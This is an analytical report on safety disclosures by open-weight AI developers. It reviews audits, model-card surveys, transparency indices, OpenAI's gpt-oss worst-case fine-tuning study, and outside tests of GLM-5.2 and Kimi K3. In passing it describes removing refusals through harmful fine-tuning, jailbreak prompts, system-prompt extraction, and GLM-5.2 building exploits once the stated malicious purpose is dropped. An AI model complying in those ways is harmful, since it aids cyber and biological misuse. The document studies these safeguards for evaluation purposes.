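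IBM is much more precise about low-quality text in the next paragraph of the Granite 3.0 report. It removed documents with a bullet-point ratio above 90% or a symbol-to-word ratio above 10%, and code files in which fewer than 25% of the characters were letters. It also reports that training the largest model took 832,102 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). IBM could probably publish its limit on profanity too, since it is hard to see how an attacker would use either that or the bullet-point limit.

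Outsiders could work out some of this. IBM has published its HAP detector, and some of the company's largest data sources, such as the web dataset FineWeb, are public. A university group could run the detector on a sample of FineWeb and measure how much text each possible threshold would remove, though it still would not know which threshold IBM chose.

IBM also reports excluding web addresses on an internal blocking list and putting every dataset through a clearance process covering ownership, licences and personal information. It generated example conversations from a list of seven risk categories, including malicious use, discrimination and societal risks such as disinformation. Safety examples made up 1% of the data for the first stage of fine-tuning and 30% for the later stage that trained the model on human preferences. Like other refusal training, these examples do not remove any dangerous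 knowledge the model has.

IBM has disclosed more about its training data outside its technical report. It names the five largest public sources in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, part of an index that asks companies standard questions about their models. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes the company's data preparation tools, which IBM gave to the Linux Foundation along with the recipe for GneissWeb, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens. Casper and colleagues read only technical reports and model cards, so they would have left disclosures like these out of the Granite row.

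### Curation for quality, and refusal training: Phi-4

The Phi-4 row has a lower rating, "a paragraph", and raises a different problem. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes data curation at length, but that curation is for quality, which does not count under the audit's rules. Microsoft had a language model judge around a million examples, trained small classifiers on those judgements, and used the classifiers to select the best documents from the web, a small fraction of the total, favouring academic papers, educational forums and programming tutorials.

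Abdin and colleagues added safety data after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. They fine-tuned the model on about 8 billion tokens of conversation in which safety was one topic among several, then ran two rounds of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The category "unknown + safety data" made up 3,000 of roughly 250,000 pairs (about 1%) in the first round and about 44,000 of roughly 842,000 (about 5%) in the second. "Unknown" probably refers to questions the model cannot answer, which developers include to reduce fabricated answers. If so, these percentages overstate the share of safety data, but the report does not break the category down, so readers can't tell by how much.

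Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the paragraph-length descriptions in their table concern safety fine-tuning in the middle or later stages of training, whereas tamper resistance may depend on filtering the pretraining data. They do not name the models, but Phi-4 appears to be one of them. Elsewhere they exclude ordinary safety fine-tuning from their five categories. If they had applied that exclusion strictly here, the Phi-4 cell would arguably be empty, and the number of language models with relevant curation would fall from six to five or fewer.

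Later reports on the Phi family follow a similar approach. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes its safety training after pretraining as almost identical to the previous generation's and refers readers to a separate Phi-3 safety paper for details. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) is more helpful because it names four public safety datasets, which another developer could download and use. However, Microsoft again used its safety data to teach the model which requests to decline.

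A second audit of Phi-4 shows how much the result depends on what the auditors look for. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) compares companies' conduct with promises they had made to the US government. Microsoft got credit for reporting the results of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but none for its safety evaluations, because the Phi-4 report has no results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In Casper and colleagues' table, by contrast, red teaming a model as released earns no credit, because the testers do not modify the weights, and a paragraph on curation earns the same rating whether or not it deals with biological weapons.

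### How far the ratings can be trusted

Length is a poor guide to quality, and Casper and colleagues say they did not assess the substance or effectiveness of what developers described. Their top rating covers both a dedicated section and a dedicated paper, so IBM's six sentences on offensive language and malware get the same rating as OpenAI's entire paper on tampering with gpt-oss. Another developer could learn far more from OpenAI's paper.

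An empty cell is just as easy to misread. Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. Documentation with an empty row may still cover safety, because the five categories exclude general safety training, ordinary evaluations and acceptable use policies. They also exclude separate filter models such as NVIDIA's NemoGuard, although Casper and colleagues call these meaningful contributions. Leaving filters out fits the audit's purpose, but it makes Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, which have all published them, look less active than they are.

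As with Granite, the documents used for DeepSeek-R1 and FLUX are an awkward match for their rows in the table. For DeepSeek-R1, Casper and colleagues cite an article published in *Nature* in September 2025, months after people had begun using the model. For FLUX, they used the only technical report available on any FLUX model, which came out after one of the deepfake studies that led them to include FLUX. These choices were reasonable, but they mean that the table does not quite show what developers had disclosed on the day they released each model, which is when a reporting norm would apply.

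Casper and colleagues chose these models because they were popular or because people had misused them, so six in ten is not an estimate for open-weight models in general. Surveys that search hundreds of model cards for keywords are better suited to making that estimate. The sample omits Meta and Mistral, two of the best-known open-weight developers, without explanation. Their absence could matter in a table with so few entries. UK AISI names Meta among the companies that have reported looking into filtering harmful content, so including it might have added a tenth filled cell.

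The table is also a snapshot from October 2025, and developers have since replaced many of these models. IBM has released Granite 4.0 with cryptographic signatures, according to *IBM's Granite and contributions to LF AI & Data*, a discussion on an open-source forum. A signature is a modest form of provenance. It lets users check that a file is IBM's original, but it would not help an investigator recognise a fine-tuned copy under another name. Z.ai, whose GLM-4.5 has an empty row, has since released GLM-5.3 in stages, so repeating the exercise now would probably produce at least one entry under staged deployment.

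## Counts across hundreds of model cards

Whereas Casper and colleagues reviewed sixteen models, Chae and colleagues took the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and checked each one for a model card, a licence, an acceptable use policy and words connected with safety.

Of the 500 models, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 425 (85.0%) had an explicit licence, and 376 (75.2%) had what Chae and colleagues call safety-specific fields. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy.

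A search can find a licence or a use policy fairly reliably, because each is either present or absent, but a "safety-specific field" is much vaguer. Chae and colleagues do not define the term, and they add that developers often bury safety information in a general README file rather than a separate section. The 75.2% may be little more than the share of cards with at least one safety word somewhere in the text.

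The share of models with a usage policy depends heavily on how Alibaba is counted, because its Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Including it would nearly double the share, to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right, since someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face could use it for years without learning that the policy exists. Most Qwen models also carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights to use, change and share a work for any purpose, so Alibaba forbids on its website some uses that the licence appears to allow. Permissive licences of this kind cover 61.4% of the 500 models.

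### Developers matter, downloads don't

Cards from Meta and Google contain many safety words, and cards for Qwen contain few. Chae and colleagues also converted the text of each card into numbers that represent its meaning, and plotted the results. Cards from the same large developer tended to be close together, while those from the many smaller developers were widely spread.

A model's popularity, measured by downloads, accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how many safety words its card contained (R² < 0.01). Models from DeepSeek and Mistral, for example, were among both the sparsely and the extensively documented ones.

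The survey is some evidence that more popular models are not better documented, even though they might be expected to attract more scrutiny. However, all 500 models were already popular, so the survey cannot show how their documentation compares with that of models few people have used.

The finding about developers also needs some care because a company with dozens of models usually writes one card and edits it for each release. The 96 Qwen cards therefore do not represent 96 separate decisions about what to disclose. The survey covers far fewer than 500 independent cases, and some clustering by developer was inevitable.

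This is fairly good news for anyone who wants a reporting norm. If Alibaba alone added a paragraph about data filtering to its standard model card, nearly a fifth of the most downloaded models could soon include that paragraph.

### How 256 cards came to mention weapons

Chae and colleagues found that 256 of the 500 cards contained a keyword from their category for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) matters. This is hard to reconcile with the close reading of sixteen models, which found almost no reported safeguards. If half of popular model cards discussed weapons of mass destruction, more developers would probably have described safeguards against them.

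The keyword list explains this. Chae and colleagues based it on a list of AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and sorted the words into twelve categories. The CBRN category has eight entries: "CBRN", "nuclear", "weapon", and any word that begins with "chemi", "biolog", "radiolog", "danger" or "capabilit". The "capabilit" entry is the problem, because "capabilities" is one of the most ordinary words in a model card.

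A hypothetical model card that says "The model has strong reasoning capabilities in twelve languages" would be counted in the CBRN category because "capabilities" is on that category's keyword list, even though the sentence is about languages. The word is also on the list for information security, the largest category with 288 models, so the card would be counted there too.

A vague warning can make a card count for even more categories. If the developer adds, "This model may have dangerous capabilities, so please use it responsibly," the card counts for CBRN, for information security, and for dangerous, violent or hateful content. It does so even though the developer has not reported testing the model for anything or removing anything from its data.

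A second developer might write, "Before training, we removed the 3% of web documents that our classifier linked to pathogen enhancement." This describes an actual safeguard and gives a number, but it contains no keywords from any of the twelve categories. Based on these sentences alone, the first developer would appear in three categories and the second in none.

Chae and colleagues do not break the 256 cards down by word, so it is unclear how many qualified only because of "capabilities". At most 183 of them can contain a word beginning with "danger", because such words also belong to the category for dangerous, violent or hateful content. That category is not among the three largest, and the third largest has 183 models. At least 73 cards must therefore have qualified through some other word. "Capabilities" is the obvious candidate, although the card for a model built to read medical papers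 might well mention biology for reasons unrelated to misuse. Some of the 256 cards presumably do discuss weapons.

The two results are compatible because Chae and colleagues counted words, whereas Casper and colleagues looked for descriptions of particular practices. Chae and colleagues recognize this difference and complain that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as a note that the model "may generate harmful content", without saying how the developer tested the model, which failures it saw, or what kind of attack makes the safeguards fail.

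Keyword counts are still useful for measuring coverage, though low counts are more reliable than high ones. A search can miss a single sentence about filtering, as in the example above, but a developer could hardly write a full section on misuse without using any of the listed words. If the 75.2% figure does rest on keywords, the absence of those words from the remaining 24.8% of cards is stronger evidence of non-disclosure than their presence in the 75.2% is of disclosure.

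Chae and colleagues use the number of keywords to measure how thorough the documentation is, but that number will tend to rise with the length of the card, whatever the card is about. A word search also cannot establish whether a statement is true, which would require testing the model or checking the developer's records. Nobody has matched these counts with data on misuse, so they cannot show whether models with fuller cards cause less harm.

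### Letting language models grade the documents

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face model cards on whether they covered each of eleven topics in detail, only mentioned it or left it out.

The cards covered technical topics much more often than safety topics. More than 90% described the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the metrics used to evaluate it. About 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias and fairness, and about 60% named uses for which the model was unsuitable. Only about 20% discussed interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings. Developers who mentioned safety topics often did so superficially. Interpretability is the only topic below 50% among the figures Mamirov and colleagues give in the text, so the gap is a little smaller than they suggest in one caption, where they write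 that safety-critical topics often fall below that level.

The model cards examined used 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and even licence information appeared under eight. This makes automatic comparison difficult, because a program that looks for a heading such as "Limitations" will miss the same section if a developer calls it "Known issues".

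To score models on a larger scale, Mamirov and colleagues built an automated system. For each item on a checklist, it searches the web for model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then independently use the results to label the item detailed, mentioned or absent, and the system takes the majority label. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. They do not report how often the three language models agreed with a human reader.

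The items carry different weights, which add up to 100:

| Section of the checklist | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 |
| Critical risk | 20 |
| Model details | 15 |
| Model data | 15 |
| Intended use | 10 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 |

xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The 50 models lost 148 points between them on deception, 124 on hallucination and 116 on child safety. Each of these items is worth four points per model, or 200 points in all, so the models lost about three quarters of the available points on deception and well over half on the other two.

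Mamirov and colleagues also read the documents for five leading models of late 2025 themselves. They found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 had the most detailed reporting on whole systems. The documentation for Meta's Llama 4, the only open-weight model of the five, covered safeguards, critical risks, environmental footprint and fine-tuning.

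These scores are a poor guide to the safeguards that matter for open weights. Risk mitigations are worth only four points, so a developer could write nothing under that heading and still score 96. A developer can earn another six points for describing how it processed its training data, which could include filtering, but no item covers what the model can do after someone has fine-tuned it to be harmful. The point allocation does suit a reader who mainly wants to know which dangers a developer tested for.

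Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers might write their documents to maximise the score, but think the risk is limited because the system gives more credit for detail than for a mere mention. This scoring helps against a one-line disclaimer, but less against a company that writes at length about its tests of the unmodified model.

### Open and closed developers in two indices

Two regular indices score companies, not individual documents, and at first sight they disagree about open-weight developers.

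Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The researchers invited the companies to submit reports, and gathered the information themselves for six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The average score was 41. The five open-weight developers scored higher than the eight closed ones overall and in every domain.

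Scores varied very widely around that average. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, whereas DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. The three companies average 51, but without IBM the average is 29, well below that for all companies. Meta also finished in the bottom half. Stanford CRFM concludes that open developers tend to be more transparent, but that openness does not guarantee transparency. Selling to businesses may matter more. On the index's "upstream" indicators, which concern how a company builds its models, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses received about five times as many points on average as the rest. Companies in general scored poorly on training data, which is what anyone interested in filtering would most want them to disclose.

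The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers safety practices more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, using 37 indicators that they weighted as they saw fit. The overall score is an average on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

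The table shows the overall results and the results for the two domains closest to safety reporting. It separates companies that had released the weights of their best models from those that had not.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best model closed** | | | |
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | B- |
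| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D |
| **Best model open-weight** | | | |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | D- |

The three open-weight companies average 0.56, compared with 1.63 for the other six. Most of that gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other three closed companies average 0.95, and Z.ai scored slightly higher than two of them. With only three open-weight companies, two Chinese and one French, nobody can separate the effect of open weights from those of size, money or nationality.

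The two indices also classify companies differently. Stanford CRFM treated Meta and Alibaba as open-weight developers in December 2025. By summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute was assessing both on closed flagship models, Muse Spark and Qwen 3.5 Max, though both had released other models openly. Another of its tables lists Meta's frontier weights as available for private hosting, which may be an outdated entry based on the Llama models. The safety index does not include IBM, which raised Stanford's open-weight average considerably.

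These differences explain most of the disagreement between the two indices. DeepSeek did badly in both, and Alibaba and Meta did no better than middling in either. A company that publishes its weights, as IBM does, can easily earn points for describing its architecture and licence, but those descriptions count for very little with a panel assessing how the company tests for dangerous abilities.

xAI is a striking example of how much depends on the method. It reached about 80% from Mamirov and colleagues, 14 out of 100 from Stanford CRFM, and an F from the Future of Life Institute's panel. Mamirov and colleagues measured whether a web search finds detailed text on a list of topics, most heavily weighted towards safety. Stanford CRFM asked whether the company discloses a hundred specific things, many of them about how it builds its models. The panel judged how well the company manages risk,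 and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment. None of these results need be wrong, but someone who saw only the first would get a very flattering picture of xAI.

### When silence counts as absence

One of the safety index's 37 indicators covers whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute records "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for the open models of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral, Alibaba, Meta and xAI.

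This seems to rest mostly on the companies not having mentioned any tamper resistance. It would be important evidence if it rested on tests or on statements by the companies. The links supporting the DeepSeek and Z.ai entries lead to the download pages of older models, and the Mistral link leads to a web search for the model's name. The conclusion may well be true, since tamper resistance is hard to achieve and a company that had achieved it would probably advertise it. Still, Casper and colleagues were more careful in the same situation and wrote "no mention".

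The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose, and that it can't check most company claims independently. Its reviewers gave DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba an F for risk assessment because they had little or nothing to assess.

Chinese rules require companies to file information about their algorithms and to carry out security assessments before deploying some services, and the institute notes that voluntary public commitments are less common in China than in the United States. A Chinese developer may therefore have given a regulator information that it left out of its model card. This probably does not explain the whole gap, because no binding national rule in China explicitly covers risk assessment for the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

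### Has reporting improved?

Older surveys found even less documentation. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024) found that developers had documented risks for only about 2.2% of ready-to-use models on Hugging Face. In a closer analysis of 7,903 projects, those that reported evaluations were also more likely to document risks, but among 789 entries on a popular leaderboard, the better performers were less likely to do so. According to Chae and colleagues, a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues found notable gaps in how developers described limitations and evaluation.

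The 2.2% from 2024 and the 75.2% from 2026 can't be meaningfully compared, so they are not evidence of improvement. Chakraborti and colleagues looked at hundreds of thousands of models, many of them amateur projects, while Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most downloaded. The two studies also measured different things.

The average score on Stanford CRFM's index fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, which seems to suggest the opposite. Some of the fall must come from changes to the index, though it is hard to tell how much. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators, made several of them stricter and added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes 2025 as a year of declining transparency, probably because of the fall in this index.

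A better sign of decline is that companies cooperated less. All nine companies that appeared in both editions prepared reports for the researchers in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral stopped doing so in 2025, leaving seven. However, IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, both improved significantly on a harder test, so they almost certainly started disclosing more.

Keyword searches could eventually provide a better trend, because they take little effort and anyone can repeat them with exactly the same words. For misuse safeguards, the list would first need to drop "capabilities" and add phrases such as "removed from the training data" or "after adversarial fine-tuning". These changes would bring the search much closer to the practices that Casper and colleagues looked for. Someone would still have to read a sample of the matches, since "removed from the training data" could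 also refer to duplicates.

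## What individual releases reported and what outside testers found

Surveys can show how little most developers disclose, but individual releases give a better idea of what a full disclosure contains and how a developer's account compares with what outside testers find. Nearly all the releases with enough on record are famous, because testers focus on the models that worry them, so these releases are a poor guide to the thousands of open models from smaller developers.

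### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 account of gpt-oss is probably still the fullest for an open release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as dangerous as they could make it, and tested that version. They object to how developers had reported on earlier open models such as Gemma and Llama 3, which was to measure how often the released model refused unsafe requests, because an attacker would fine-tune the model first.

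Testing a model as released and testing a copy trained to comply with unsafe requests can give opposite results. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the released model scored 1.000 on the company's standard tests for sexual content about minors and for violent crime, meaning an automated grader found none of its answers unsafe. Wallace and colleagues then trained a copy to comply with unsafe requests. The copy refused almost none of them and kept its general ability.

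Wallace and colleagues asked how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and whether it would advance what open models could do in biology and cybersecurity. They also asked how much, and how easily, a determined attacker could raise its scores. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, already set a threshold for judging the answers. In biology, a model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues left that out because gpt-oss was nowhere near High and they thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

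Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who is technically skilled, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This is a sensible upper limit, since an attacker with greater means could build their own model and would need OpenAI's less. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. They trained one version for biology, which could browse the web, and another for cybersecurity.

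For comparison, they chose three open models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it (finding prompts that get past its safeguards). The table gives the results for the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The last column uses whichever expert score OpenAI had adopted as its baseline.

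| Test | Against o3 | Against the open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge in biology | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Below 80% |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Below 54% |
| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three | Above roughly 20% |
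| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three | Below 36.4% |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared | No human score |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Level, at 0% | Not compared | No human score |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that mostly does worse than o3 should be below High too. The margin may have been small in biology, because by then OpenAI was treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

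Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it improved. The cyber scores hardly moved. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles, mostly from hacking competitions, but its gain on the professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. They estimate it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early, which specialist cyber training did little to fix.

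Harmful fine-tuning added little cyber capability here, but that result may not carry over to newer models, such as those from 2026. A model that already handles long tasks well could gain more from specialist training.

### Where the study could be wrong

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and did not give the three open models they compared it with the same tools. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look more dangerous, relative to those models, than it was. This is the right direction for a safety study to err, because the bias works against OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk.

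Other limits could make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The specialist training data was fairly small and the tools were basic. Wallace and colleagues also did not train the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which a patient attacker could try to find. (Whether the filtering had any effect is a separate question, which belongs with the experiments on safeguards.)

OpenAI's tests also don't match its threshold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts misuse evaluations into automated tests, red teaming by experts, and human trials that compare people with and without the model. OpenAI relied mainly on automated tests, with some red teaming by outsiders. But it defines High in biology by how much a novice gains, and only a human trial measures that directly. A model could score badly on finding errors in protocols and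 still greatly help someone who has never seen a protocol, or score well and be no help because the novice can't carry out the advice.

The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss depended heavily on timing. According to the model card, OpenAI began with DeepSeek-R1-0528 as its main open comparison. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Then Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Had OpenAI published the weights a few weeks earlier, the same model would have counted as a bigger step beyond existing open models. SecureBio did not test Qwen3 Thinking or Kimi K2, so the evidence that they had caught up comes only from OpenAI.

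Wallace and colleagues recognise that, with a moving baseline, a series of small steps could take open models to High or beyond. They recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. That is good advice, though their argument for releasing gpt-oss relies on both.

The two OpenAI documents differ slightly on two results. According to the paper, models could make some progress on the simulated networks when given hints, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario, even with hints. The paper also puts the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on practical biology knowledge, while the model card lists o3 as the best performer. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card uses the released one, which may account for both differences. Neither difference would change the conclusion. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned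 versions, so an outsider would have to repeat the fine-tuning to resolve the discrepancies.

### What the outside reviewers did

Before the release, OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and the AI evaluation organisation METR to review its method. It sent them an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and training, and gave them an hour to question the authors.

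The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training data on correcting lab protocols, which made its simulated attacker stronger, and wrote a new test from protocols not available online, so the model could not have seen the answers. It also replaced an outdated virology test and tried a stronger way of running the model on cyber tasks.

The reviewers marked 12 recommendations as high urgency. OpenAI acted on nine and explained why it rejected the other three. One of the three was to apply the stronger way of running the model to every test, which OpenAI thought would add little. Another was to drop one of the protocol tests from its thresholds because the test covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap. OpenAI neither adopted nor described eight less urgent recommendations.

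This review was serious by the standards of open-weight releases, but it covered only the method. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged the results and concluded that, even with strong fine-tuning, gpt-oss did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The company then decided to release it. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings "contributed to our decision", and that OpenAI also considered threat models and available safeguards.

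Wallace and colleagues considered one objection to reporting norms, that detailed reports will help attackers, and answered it by publishing only their general approach, which anyone familiar with the field would have guessed. Other developers can still learn a good deal from the study, including which steps helped and which wasted effort. For example, asking many copies of the model the same biology question and taking the most common answer did not raise the scores.

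OpenAI also disclosed that both gpt-oss models were worse than its closed o4-mini at following a company's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, gpt-oss-120b resisted attempts to extract its hidden instructions 83% of the time, against 99% for o4-mini. This matters to firms that rely on such instructions to keep their chatbots safe, and they would have had to discover the weakness themselves if OpenAI had not reported it.

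### DeepSeek-R1 before and after peer review

DeepSeek's technical report on R1, released with the weights in January 2025, discussed safety mainly as one aim of the last stage of training, which rewarded harmless answers as well as helpful ones. The version published in *Nature* that September included a statement on ethics and safety, and a supplement with results from public and in-house safety tests, in several languages and against jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher when combined with a filtering system on the server.

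Peer review seems to have prompted at least part of this. *Nature*'s news staff reported that DeepSeek had clarified the model's safety and its training data in response to reviewers' comments. Peer review can therefore lead a developer to disclose information it left out of its first report, but it is slow. The reviewed version came eight months after the weights, far too late to change the release.

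The additions also mostly concern the model as released. DeepSeek acknowledged in the *Nature* article that others could fine-tune a public model to weaken its protections, but did not report trying this. Even this fuller version has an empty row in Casper and colleagues' audit.

### GLM-5.2: refusals that depend on the framing

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave the model offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses, and that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

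CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that the model has some refusal training. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) over as many as 300 messages.

The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 responds to the stated purpose of a request. The exploit tasks included no stated malicious purpose, and a security researcher might well request the same work. SaferAI's tasks were probably more like these than like CAISI's 30 requests, in which case the two findings are compatible. SaferAI's finding matters more for misuse, because a criminal can leave the purpose out of the request.

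CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. This is somewhat at odds with SaferAI's finding of no refusals, though the two organizations used different questions, and CAISI keeps its own private.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so it tested only the safeguards in the weights. It tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters the provider runs. The results are a fair comparison of how easy the systems are to misuse, but not of refusal training, since some of the American refusals may come from a filter that Z.ai could also run on its own service.

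CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested the model with its trained refusals in place. Removing those refusals is routine. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight model has a version without refusals. He sells protection against such versions, and "every" is surely too strong for obscure models, but it is reasonable to assume one exists for a model as prominent as GLM-5.2.

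How much this matters depends on what the model can do. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The security company Irregular also tested the model, running the weights on its own machines. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular's paper, reports that the model did best on narrow technical tasks, solving three that required several steps of exploitation and a change of plan after a first failure. The model was weaker in longer attack scenarios and open-ended research on real targets.

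### What Z.ai chose to report

CAISI looked for Z.ai's own results in each area it tested. Z.ai had published none for cyber capabilities, safeguards, or agent security, which is a model's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the emails or documents it reads. The Next Web reports that Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Z.ai filtered the data.

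Z.ai did report on coding, placing GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, which the model could not have seen in training. Developers often choose comparisons that suit them, and Z.ai's may be no more selective than usual.

Outside testing found some strengths in GLM-5.2 that Z.ai had not reported. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on agent security, and none hijacked the model. GLM-5.2 also held out longer against automated attacks than other open models, though not as long as the closed American ones. Z.ai would have had good reason to advertise these results if it had known about them. It may never have run the tests, or may have thought that its customers wouldn't care.

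Two months later, Z.ai reported more about GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks and published cyber results. Axios reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working exploits, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 trailed only those two among the models it tested.

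These figures help readers judge the danger, but they could equally be used in advertising. They measure ability and don't show how well the safeguards work. Z.ai had also deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, so the staged deployment was a response to a danger that the company's own training had increased. There is a good case for such training, since defenders need to find the same flaws, but a full safety report would explain how the company weighed this benefit against the added danger.

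The release alarmed some competitors. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warning that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The article suggests that the threat may be smaller than he fears, because Kimi K3 had done poorly at the most serious kind of exploit. This is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, since Kimi K3 is another company's model and, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is much nearer the frontier. Barry's estimate for Epoch AI, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber, is a better reason to doubt that it has caught up.

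### Kimi K3: tested before the weights came out

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, when a serious finding could still have delayed the release of the weights.

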